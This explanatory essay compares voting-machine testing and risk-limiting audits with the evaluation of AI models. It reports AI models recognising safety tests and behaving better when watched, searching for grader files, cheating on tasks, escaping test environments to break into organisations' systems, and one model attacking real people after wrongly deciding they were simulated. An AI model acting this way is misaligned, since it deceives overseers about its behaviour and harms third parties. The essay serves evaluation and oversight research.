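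HackerOne (2026) published a template in January that any of its customers can adopt for AI research. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorized, agrees not to take legal action, exempts testers from some of its terms of service and supports them if a third party makes a claim against them. These promises closely follow the legal half of the 2024 proposal but mostly omit the technical half. The exemption removes one reason to close a tester's account, but HackerOne's announcement mentions no appeal and no duty to restore access.

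The template also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on another company's model. The bank can authorize tests of its assistant, but the model's developer may still see repeated jailbreak attempts and suspend the account the assistant runs on. A tester would need promises from both the bank and the developer.

The EU comes closer to protecting access. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow conditions on matters such as user data and disclosure. The code is voluntary, and companies set their own criteria for accepting evaluators.

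Britain's efforts to protect good-faith security researchers by statute have been slow and narrow. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security research policy, reported in September that a parliamentary committee had not yet reached an amendment on protecting these researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. The amendment would only require the government to report on whether they need a legal defense. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* said a proposed defense would cover 300 of 69,600 researchers. A law that protects conduct, as the American copyright exemption does, can also cover a student or an artist who would not be on any official list.

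Developers have been restricting access to their most dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI began vetting users before giving them access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and Google released a cybersecurity model only to "trusted defenders". Policy Pulse reports that neither company had published its criteria. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, after earlier models had escaped from test environments and broken into three organizations' systems. It now requires outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened environment with no internet access by default.

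These restrictions are hard to fault for a model that can break into computers on its own. The 2024 proposal dealt mainly with models that might write something harmful, and a promise never to suspend a good-faith tester's account would be reckless for a model that can attack a hospital. But the danger doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret, or suspending someone for checking whether an ordinary released chatbot gives bad medical advice, which any customer could discover by accident.

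## What does passing a test prove?

Even a tester with full legal protection and unlimited access can only report how a system behaved during the test. Anyone who relies on the result also needs to know how the system behaves the rest of the time. In *They may look and look, yet not see*, Stark and Xie (2022) calculated how much testing it would take to show how ballot-marking devices behave outside tests, and concluded that it is far more than election officials can do.

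An audit of paper ballots can't catch votes that a device misprinted, so Stark and Xie asked whether testing could. They assume an attacker who wants to change an outcome without anyone noticing, knows how officials plan to test, can read each device's settings and history, and has an accurate picture of how people vote. The officials don't know which contest is under attack, and privacy law stops them from watching voters. Assuming that the attacker knows the testing plan is reasonable, since many people have to know it. The assumption about voting patterns is harder to meet, because although Stark and Xie suggest that an attacker could gather the data with malware in an earlier election, a first-time attacker wouldn't have it.

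### Three ways to test a ballot-marking device

Before an election, officials run logic and accuracy tests, in which they enter choices on a voting device and check that the printout matches. If malware changes one ballot in 100 at random, 300 test ballots have a 95% chance of including at least one altered printout, because the chance that none is altered is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Running 300 tests would take about 25 hours on one device.

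A real attacker would choose which votes to change and when. Malware that favors Alice would leave votes for Alice alone, and it could stay inactive until election day. It could also target voters who are unlikely to notice, such as those who use the audio interface or a language other than English. Officials can't test every combination, because a ballot with 20 contests and four candidates in each can be filled in more than a trillion ways, even without varying the language or font size.

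Parallel testing, also called live testing, runs the same check on election day. Stark and Xie first consider an ideal version, in which officials can compare randomly chosen printouts with what the voters wanted. Their example is a contest with 4,470 voters, the median turnout in American election jurisdictions in 2020. Changing 23 ballots could shift the margin by more than 1%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 23, officials would need to check about 545 printouts, or 12% of the total.

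Officials can't ask voters what they wanted, so they have to make up test votes that resemble real ones. Stark and Xie calculated that for a 95% chance of catching changes to 5% of the votes, officials would have to observe at least 1.08 million voters in detail to imitate them well enough, even if they could then run unlimited tests. Turnout was lower than that in 99.7% of jurisdictions.

The last figure is a worst case, in which the attacker knows exactly where the officials' model of voters is wrong. A handful of tests might catch a clumsier attacker. Parallel testing could therefore still be worth doing, but a clean result doesn't prove that the outcome was right. If a test catches a device misprinting, officials can't tell which votes it changed, and Stark and Xie see no remedy except a new election.

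The third method relies on voters to notice errors. Someone who spots a mistake on the printout can return it as a spoiled ballot and start again, so a rise in spoiled ballots may be a sign of trouble. But voters also spoil ballots through their own mistakes. In a county with 10,000 voters, where 0.5% normally spoil a ballot, officials would expect about 50 spoiled ballots. An attacker can shift the margin by 1% by switching 50 votes. If 7% of the affected voters notice, the attack adds three or four spoiled ballots to a total that can easily vary by seven from one election to the next.

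Stark and Xie worked out how many voters a contest would need before this signal stood out. These figures assume that 0.5% of ballots are normally spoiled and allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing an attack:

| Margin | Voters needed if 7% notice | Voters needed if 25% notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 451,411 | 37,334 |
| 3% | 52,310 | 4,651 |
| 5% | 19,573 | 1,838 |

In practice the problem is worse, because nobody knows the normal rate of spoiled ballots in advance. It changes with the ballot design and the number of contests. Relying on spoiled ballots also lets troublemakers legally cast doubt on an election by encouraging people to spoil their ballots.

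### Do voters notice?

Defenders of ballot-marking devices reply that every voter can test the device by reading the printout before casting it, and that people who mark ballots by hand make mistakes too. The devices can also warn voters who have skipped a contest, and they let many people with disabilities vote without help. Stark and Xie accept that some devices may be the best option for voters with particular disabilities, but they doubt that other voters check their printouts carefully enough to protect the result.

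Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested this at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* They converted old touchscreen voting machines into ballot-marking devices and programmed them to change the vote in one contest on every printout. The 241 participants thought the study was about how easy the machines were to use. Without prompting, 40% looked over their printouts and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

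Each ballot that a voter corrects adds a complaint and forces the attacker to alter another ballot. Bernhard and colleagues give the example of a polling place with 1,000 voters and a 1% margin, where an attacker needs five switched votes to go uncorrected. If voters correct 20% of the altered ballots, the attacker has to alter 6.25 on average, and poll workers hear 1.25 complaints. If voters correct 80%, the attacker has to alter 25 and poll workers hear 20 complaints, which might lead someone to investigate. At the 6.6% rate found in the libraries, poll workers would hear a complaint at only about one polling place in three.

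The study also gives the defenders some support. When poll workers reminded people to check their printouts, the average reporting rate rose to 14%. When people also had a written list of candidates to vote for, and stuck to it, 73% reported the error. But the researchers supplied the list and encouraged people to use it, whereas real voters would have to bring their own. On the other hand, the stakes were lower than in a real election, which may have made people less careful. Bernhard and colleagues say hand-marked ballots are the safer choice until someone shows voters checking well in real elections.

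A complaint doesn't prove much either. When officials in Nashville heard that a machine had switched a vote three times, they decided that the voter had touched the wrong part of the screen. They may well have been right, but officials would probably reach the same conclusion about the first few complaints in a real attack.

### Brazil's argument about sample size

Officials who can't test every machine have to choose a sample. Suppose someone has altered 1 machine in 1,000 and officials draw 600 at random. The chance that they miss every altered machine is 0.999<sup>600</sup>, or about 55%, so they have a 45% chance of drawing at least one. They would need to draw about 3,000 to raise that to 95%. Even then, drawing an altered machine helps only if it misbehaves during the test.

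Brazil had a public argument about numbers like these in 2022. Its voting machines print no ballot for the voter to check, so officials have no paper ballots to audit by hand. Instead, they hold an integrity test on election day, in which they take some machines out of service, enter votes they have recorded separately and compare the totals. The armed forces, which had a representative on the country's Election Transparency Commission, complained that the sample was too small. The electoral court, TSE, published a technical reply.

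The court planned to test 648 machines out of about 465,500, with between 20 and 33 in each state. The armed forces assumed that 5% of machines might be faulty and wanted a 95% chance of catching at least one in each state. A state with 20 tested machines had only about a 64% chance, according to the court's table. The court replied that the states should be considered together. If 5% of machines were faulty everywhere, the chance that all 648 tests would miss them was 0.0000000000003%.

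Both calculations are correct, but they describe different attacks. The court's figure applies to a fault spread evenly across the country. Someone who wanted to steal one governor's race would alter machines only in that state, and tests in other states would not detect the change. In São Paulo, for example, an attacker who altered 5% of the machines, more than 5,000, would face only 33 tests and have about an 18% chance of escaping them all. The court rejected separate samples because every machine runs the same software, but a successful attack could make some machines run different software.

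The court also argued that a realistic rate of faulty machines was 0.01%, because the system had gone more than two decades without a known fraud. With that assumption, it calculated a margin of error of only 0.44 percentage points for a state with 20 tests. The armed forces had assumed 50%, which gives a margin of about 22 points. Statisticians often use 50% when they know nothing about the true rate, though nobody seriously thought that half the machines were faulty. The court's assumption is a bigger problem, because the margin is small only if nearly all the machines are sound, which is what the test was supposed to check. If 0.01% of the machines, or about 47, really were faulty, 648 random draws would have only a 6% chance of including one.

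The draws were also not fully random. Political parties and other monitoring bodies could each pick a polling section the day before the vote, and officials drew lots to fill any remaining places. The court said this let the parties and monitoring bodies look wherever they had suspicions. That is a sensible reason, but the probabilities on both sides of the argument assume random draws.

The armed forces' best point was that a malicious program could detect the integrity test. Many Brazilian voters identify themselves with a fingerprint, which unlocks the machine, but officials had to switch this requirement off for the test. A program could count correctly whenever votes arrived without fingerprints, so it would pass even if officials tested every machine in the country. The armed forces suggested holding the test at polling places, where real voters could volunteer to unlock the machine.

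### Software that recognizes a test

Volkswagen used this kind of trick in its diesel cars. The software recognized the conditions of an official emissions test and limited pollution during the test but not on the road. Stark and Xie warn that voting machines are open to the same attack if officials set particular machines aside for testing or test on a schedule. Malware can check the clock, the time between voters and how long each voter takes. If officials test less when there is a queue, the malware can act only then.

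An AI model can pick up clues from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested. A tester might invent a company with an implausible name, or leave a password where no real employee would. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described models searching their test environment for files with names such as "grader.py", which might show how their work would be scored.

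A malicious voting program can detect a test only if someone writes code to do so, but an AI model can learn from its training what tests look like and which answers they reward. An honest developer can therefore end up with a model that behaves better in tests than in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

### How often models suspect a test

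The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reported the highest recent figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) also reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*.

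A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it is, and neither the thought nor the belief necessarily changes what it does. It also matters how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, because a model that always suspects one can't use that suspicion to tell tests from real work.

Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 is stricter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes it, based on the company's system card, a published report on a model's tests. An investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But the score doesn't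 show whether the choice became better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for leaving that out.

Internal evidence is useful because models often don't mention their suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions. Anyone relying on what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling.

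The problem extends beyond one company. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% on its own measure of test awareness. The laboratories' percentages can't be ranked against one another because each laboratory used different tests and counted different things.

### Does the suspicion change what they do?

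The most direct way to find out whether a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior is to change only that suspicion. Anthropic did this with an earlier Claude model by finding patterns of internal activity that distinguish tests from ordinary conversations and suppressing them. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one of these patterns moderately increased misbehavior. The model then misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so the increase probably didn't come just from disturbing the model. Hobbhahn also reported that removing awareness of being tested made covert harmful behavior more common, and adding it made such behavior rarer.

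An easier method is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

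In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what the Volkswagen example would suggest.

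Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their scores, but telling them what the test was for moved the scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, a model that thinks it is being graded on finishing the task might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real use.

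This may explain why adding one sentence affected Fable 5.2 so much. The sentence revealed that the benchmark measured behavior, which strongly hinted at what the graders wanted. If this explanation is right, testers should worry less about whether a model suspects a test and more about whether it can guess what counts as passing.

A model that wrongly suspects its situation is simulated can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might install. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.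 Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. This is good advice, because a model that can talk itself into that belief during a test may also do so in real use.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage and found no confirmed cases. That is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have acted the same way outside the test. The sampling example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model does something harmful on one request in 1,000, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, 600 test requests would give testers a 45% chance of seeing the harm. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 24 requests could reveal the harm, and the chance would fall to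 about 2%. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 follows such a strict rule, but a clean result could be much weaker evidence even if a model followed the rule imperfectly.

### Do the election remedies help?

Stark and Xie want tests of voting machines to happen at unpredictable times and follow realistic voting patterns. Realistic tests are easier to arrange for AI, because AI companies often store their users' conversations, while ballot secrecy prevents officials from recording how people use a voting machine. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The prompts then contain few of the clues that can reveal an invented situation as a test.

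Outside testers don't usually have those records. OpenAI has checked whether public conversations could stand in for them. It took about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, had five of its models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behavior in those replies with its estimates for real use. One concern was that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may not bring out the same failures.

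Recorded conversations also contain few of the situations that worry safety researchers most, such as an agent with a chance to disable its own monitoring. Testers have to invent those situations, which reintroduces clues that the model is being tested. They also can't easily confirm that an invented test is realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that this requires comparing behavior in the test with behavior in real use, and that even tools that check a model's internals for signs it has detected a test need to be checked against real use. Before release, there is no real use to compare with, and records from an older model help only if the new one resembles it.

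Testing at random times is less useful for AI than for voting machines. A model has no equivalent of election day on which to change its behavior, and the content of a request is more likely than its timing to reveal a test. Unannounced tests still defend well against a dishonest company, which could give evaluators a more careful version of its model during an agreed test period. The company would find it much harder to identify an evaluator who sends requests from ordinary accounts at random times.

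Testing during use works better, particularly if the company examines what the model does for real customers, because then there is no test for the model to recognize. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. But by the time this kind of testing finds a problem, customers have already faced it. A company can withdraw a model within hours and search its records for other cases, which is more than officials can do with a misprinted ballot, but it can't undo an attack that an agent has carried out.

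AI testers can also suppress the suspicion inside the model, as Anthropic did, which has no close equivalent in elections. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to do this themselves. Without it, they have to take the developer's word for how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The argument is convincing, but suppression has limits. Anthropic tried suppressing several internal patterns, and only one had much effect. A model may also recognize tests in ways that nobody has found, so testers can't be sure of suppressing them all.

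## How does a risk-limiting audit limit the chance of a wrong outcome?

No amount of testing can show for certain how a voting machine behaves when nobody is testing it. A risk-limiting audit avoids this problem because it starts after the vote, when software can no longer change the paper ballots. Auditors read randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have either strong evidence that the reported winner won or a complete hand count. Philip Stark developed the first methods. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes four pilots that three counties held in 2008.

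### The guarantee

The guarantee is about elections in which the reported outcome is wrong, meaning that a full hand count of the paper would show a different winner. In such an election, the chance that the audit stops before a full hand count is at most the risk limit, written α:

P(audit stops early | reported outcome is wrong) ≤ α

If the reported result is wrong, an audit with a 5% risk limit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which then replaces that result. The guarantee covers who won, not the exact totals. It holds whether a hacked scanner or an honest mistake caused the error, as long as the paper ballots are a trustworthy record.

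The chance that a winner who passes the audit is the right one depends on how many results were wrong to begin with, so a 5% risk limit doesn't guarantee a 95% chance. Suppose auditors check 1,000 contests with a 5% risk limit, and every audit of a correct result stops early. If 10 results are wrong, at most 0.5 of them will pass on average, so more than 99.9% of the results that pass are right. If 900 are wrong, up to 45 will pass on average, along with the 100 correct ones, so almost a third of the results that pass could be wrong.

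*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) uses similar statistics to find a winner without revealing every vote. When the method names a winner, the paper says, either the outcome is correct or something happened that had a probability of at most α.

Many audit laws offer no such guarantee. In 2009, California required counties to hand-count the ballots from 1% of precincts, as Hall and colleagues report. Suppose a county has 1,000 precincts, and false totals in 20 of them change the winner. A random sample of 10 precincts will miss all 20 about 82% of the time. Finding an error doesn't by itself show that the outcome is wrong, because people and scanners almost always disagree about a few hand-marked ballots. Auditors need a rule for deciding whether the errors they found are few enough to stop the audit, and the older laws generally lacked one.

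A risk-limiting audit must also happen before the result is final. *Auditing Hamiltonian Elections* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2021) points out that Virginia held its audit after certifying the result. The audit could not stop a wrong outcome from becoming final, so technically it was not risk-limiting.

### From the storeroom to the sample

Election staff start with a ballot manifest, a list of every container of ballots and the number of ballots in each. Suppose box A holds 300 ballots, box B holds 200 and box C holds 500. The auditors number the ballots from 1 to 1,000 in that order, so ballot 413 is the 113th in box B.

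If the manifest lists 200 ballots in box B but the box holds 250, the auditors can never draw the last 50. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) write in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that a manifest error about as large as the winner's margin can void the audit's guarantee. Staff also have to count the ballots for the manifest without relying on the voting system, because otherwise the audit relies on the system to check itself, as Stark (2024) argues in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*.

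Officials must fix the reported results before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will draw. Otherwise, a cheat could correct the records in the sample and leave the others false. When Georgia audited its May 2026 primary, it posted a hash of its machine tallies on social media, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. Anyone can therefore check that the tallies the state published afterwards are the ones it had when the audit started.

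Somebody then rolls dice in public to choose a seed, the starting number for a program that generates a long list of random-looking numbers. For Georgia's November 2026 audits, randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the seed, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce the list, but nobody can predict it before the roll, because 20 dice can land in 10<sup>20</sup> ways.

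*SOBA* (2011), a proposal for audits that the public can observe, describes how to use each number to pick a ballot. The auditors take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by the total number of ballots and round up. With 1,000 ballots, 0.4123 gives ballot 413. Staff fetch that ballot and people read it. If staff can't find it, the auditors count it as a vote for the runner-up, so nobody can help the reported winner by losing ballots.

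After reading the ballots, the auditors update their measure of the evidence. They stop if the evidence is strong enough and draw more ballots if it isn't, continuing if necessary until they have read every one. Officials may also switch at any point from sampling to counting every ballot. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that this can't increase the risk of leaving a wrong result in place.

### Evidence from ballots alone

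Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob by 55% to 45%. In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors check only whether the sample supports Alice's win, without using the computer's records of individual ballots. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) introduced the version of this audit that states have tried most.

The auditors test the hypothesis that Alice did not win. A tie is the hardest case to rule out, because it looks most like a narrow win for Alice. If the reported result is right, a random ballot has a 55% chance of being for Alice, compared with 50% in a tie. A ballot for Alice is therefore 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 times as likely under the reported result as in a tie, and a ballot for Bob is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 times as likely. The auditors start with evidence of 1 and multiply it by 1.1 for each of Alice's ballots and by 0.9 for each of Bob's. After *a* ballots for Alice and *b* for Bob:

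evidence = 1.1<sup>a</sup> × 0.9<sup>b</sup>

The audit stops when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk limit. If the first ten ballots split six to four in Alice's favor, the evidence is only 1.16. If 600 ballots split 330 to 270, the same proportion as in the reported result, the evidence is 20.2, which is just enough to stop.

Logarithms give the average number of ballots needed, because they turn multiplication into addition. The target, ln 20, is about 3.0. Each ballot for Alice adds ln 1.1, or 0.0953, and each ballot for Bob subtracts 0.1054. The average gain per ballot is:

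0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.005

Dividing 3.0 by 0.005 gives 600 ballots. Luck makes a big difference, so one audit might stop after 200 while another needs more than 1,000. The number of people who voted hardly matters, so an audit of this race would take about 600 ballots in a county with 50,000 voters or in a state with five million.

### Why auditors can look after every ballot

The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each ballot is drawn, bets a tenth of their current money on Alice at even odds. A vote for Alice multiplies the money by 1.1, and a vote for Bob multiplies it by 0.9. If the election was a tie, the two are equally likely and average to 1, so the bet is fair. If Bob won, the gambler loses money on average.

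A theorem called Ville's inequality limits how lucky such a gambler can be. Someone who starts with $1, can't go into debt and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If M<sub>t</sub> is the evidence after *t* ballots and Alice did not win:

P(M<sub>t</sub> ≥ 1/α for some *t*) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. No stopping plan can make a fair game profitable, so the gambler can't finish with more than $1 on average. If the chance of reaching $20 were 6%, those wins alone would bring the average to at least 0.06 × $20 = $1.20, which is impossible.

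The words "for some *t*" mean that Ville's inequality covers every moment of the audit. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate is designed for one look at a sample whose size the tester chose in advance. If someone repeats the test after each ballot and stops at the first favorable result, each repeat is another chance for a false positive, so the true error rate can rise far above 5%. Ville's inequality already accounts for these repeated looks, so auditors can check after every ballot and stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process.

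The 5% is a worst case, and the real chance of a mistake is usually much smaller. Suppose Bob actually won by 55% to 45% and the computer swapped the totals. The cube of the evidence then shrinks on average with each ballot drawn, because 0.45 × 1.1<sup>3</sup> + 0.55 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> is slightly less than 1. The audit stops early only if the evidence reaches 20, which means its cube reaches 20<sup>3</sup>, or 8,000. By Ville's inequality, the chance of that is at most 1 in 8,000.

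BRAVO's practical weakness is that it sets the size of the bet from the reported result. If Alice really won with only 52%, a bet designed for 55% loses slightly more than it gains on the logarithmic scale. The evidence then tends to shrink, and the audit could easily end in a full hand count that confirms Alice's win, which wastes work but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues avoid the problem by letting auditors adjust the bet. The auditors multiply the evidence by 1 + λ(X − ½), where X is 1 for a vote for Alice, 0 for a vote for Bob and ½ for an invalid ballot. Setting λ to 0.2 gives the factors 1.1 and 0.9 again, and an invalid ballot leaves the evidence unchanged. The auditors may choose a new λ before each draw, based only on ballots they have already seen. If Alice's lead looks smaller than reported, they can bet less.

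The formula also works when auditors don't put ballots back after reading them, which BRAVO can't handle (Stark, 2022). The ½ that they subtract then becomes the average that the remaining ballots would have if the election were a tie. BRAVO also assumes that staff fetch one ballot at a time, but they usually fetch many at once. *MINERVA*, by Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, presents a more efficient polling audit designed for fetching ballots in batches.

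### Comparing paper with the computer's records

A comparison audit needs fewer ballots because it uses the cast vote records, which are the voting system's readings of each ballot. The system first has to commit to these readings. Auditors then check that the readings add up to the reported totals, and compare a random sample of them with the paper ballots.

Alice's reported lead of 55% to 45% is 10% of the votes. Recording one of Bob's ballots as a vote for Alice shifts the margin by two votes, so if Alice did not win, at least 5% of the records must be wrong. In that case, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ballots all match their records is at most 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which drops below 5% at 59 ballots. An audit that finds no discrepancy can therefore stop after about 60 ballots, a tenth of what ballot polling needs.

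The gap widens in closer races. If Alice leads by only 1%, wrong records for 0.5% of the ballots could change the winner, and the auditors need about 600 matches. Ballot polling needs about 60,000 ballots. The votes are ten times closer to an even split and the bet has to be ten times smaller, so the average gain per ballot is 100 times smaller. These are the approximate sample sizes for a 5% risk limit, if the reported result is accurate:

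| Reported margin | Ballot polling | Comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 3% | 6,700 | 200 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 600 |
| 0.3% | 670,000 | 2,000 |

Most statewide races have wider margins. For ballot-polling audits of 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues calculated a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

The comparison figures assume that the auditors bet everything on each ballot matching the computer's record. In the 10% example, each match multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95, or about 1.053, but a single ballot that the computer switched from Bob to Alice multiplies it by zero, and the auditors would then have to count every ballot. If they bet half as much, each match multiplies the evidence by about 1.026 and a switched ballot only halves it. They then need 116 matches instead of 59, plus about 27 more for each switched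 ballot. At a 1% margin, the smaller bet requires about 1,200 matches, the same number that Fuller and colleagues quote from a planning tool called RLACalc.

The main difficulty is finding the paper ballot that matches a given electronic record, because scanners in polling places drop ballots into a bin in no particular order and shuffle their electronic records, to protect secrecy. Officials can instead hand-count every ballot in randomly chosen batches and check each total against the scanner's, but this takes far more work. Fuller and colleagues estimate that for a 1% margin in Connecticut, people would have to read more than 500,000 ballots.

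### Turning other elections into averages

Many elections are more complicated than a race between two candidates. A method called SHANGRLA turns a wide range of them into the same statistical problem, showing that an average is greater than one half. The name stands for "Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits".

*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (Blom, Budurushi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps. The audit's designer first lists assertions that, if all true, guarantee that the reported outcome is right. For each assertion, the designer then writes a rule that gives every ballot a number from zero to some maximum. The rule must make the average over all the ballots greater than ½ if and only if the assertion is true.

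The rule for "Alice received more votes than Bob" gives 1 to a ballot for Alice, 0 to a ballot for Bob and ½ to any other. With five ballots for Alice, four for Bob and one blank, the average is 0.55. If a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the votes, the rule gives ¾ to each yes, 0 to each no and ½ to an invalid ballot. The average is exactly ½ when two-thirds vote yes, and a larger share raises it above ½. In both cases auditors can use the betting formula to test whether the average exceeds ½.

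A race with five candidates needs four assertions, one for each candidate Alice reportedly beat. The auditors test them all on the same sample, cross off each one when its evidence reaches 20, and stop when none are left. If Alice didn't win, at least one assertion is false, and the audit can't stop early unless the auditors cross it off. The chance of crossing off that assertion is at most 5%, so the auditors don't need a stricter limit when they run four tests.

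Instant-runoff elections, in which voters rank the candidates and officials eliminate the weakest one by one, are harder to reduce to assertions. Designers look for a list of assertions that together prove Alice won, so that the audit doesn't have to check every elimination. Alice may still have won even if one of these assertions is false, so some audits will go to a full count unnecessarily.

Even with SHANGRLA, auditing some elections requires checking many ballots. When Blom and colleagues simulated audits of elections in the German state of Hesse, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, the last few seats often required large samples because they depended on tiny margins.

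### What states do

Sixteen states use risk-limiting audits, according to the Texas secretary of state's office (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Texas held its first mandatory audit of this kind in November 2026, under a 2021 law. It covered contests including the US Senate race, in which Democrat James Talarico had beaten Republican Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points.

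With a lead of 12 points, a polling audit would need only about 400 ballots on average, even though roughly 10 million people voted. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan misunderstood sampling when she called the audit "worse than useless" because it examines only a fraction of the votes. The activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit," but the dice keep anyone from choosing which ballots the auditors see. Oltmann also wanted the state to publish all its chain-of-custody records, which show who held the ballots and when. This demand is reasonable because a random sample is useful only if nobody has added, removed or replaced ballots.

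Colorado has held risk-limiting audits since 2017, and they have never found a discrepancy caused by equipment not working as designed, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). After the latest audit, Secretary of State Jena Griswold said it had confirmed that the 2026 general election results "were counted accurately."

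That claim is stronger than the method supports. Stark criticized a similar one in 2024, when Colorado was auditing two contests in each jurisdiction while telling residents on its website that they could be confident in the official results. An audit of the governor's race confirms the winner but not the exact count, and it provides no guarantee about the race for county sheriff, which might appear on the same ballots but have a much smaller margin.

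In November 2026, Georgia audited more contests, 20 in all, including all 14 of its congressional races. Auditors hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, with a 5% risk limit (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026). They checked many ballots for more than one contest, making about 1.54 million checks in total. About 300 of those checks, or 0.02%, did not match. Even a high match rate can't confirm a winner without the margin, because a few hundred errors could decide a very close race.

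### Georgia in 2020

Stark's harshest criticism is of the hand count of Georgia's 2020 presidential election, which state officials called a risk-limiting audit. Joe Biden's reported lead over Donald Trump was only 0.3%, so the state decided to count all roughly five million ballots. According to the *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) by VotingWorks, the nonprofit that assisted the state, teams in all 159 counties counted 41,881 batches, and their statewide total differed from the machine count by about 0.1%. VotingWorks concluded that the audit had confirmed Biden's win.

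Stark objects to Georgia's audit, even though the state did a full hand count, which is the fallback in any risk-limiting audit, and so seems to have done more than the method requires. Stark says nobody could show that the count was complete. Georgia had no ballot manifest independent of the voting system, so the auditors had no trustworthy figure for how many ballots they should have found. Most voters had also used ballot-marking devices, and Stark doesn't trust their printouts.

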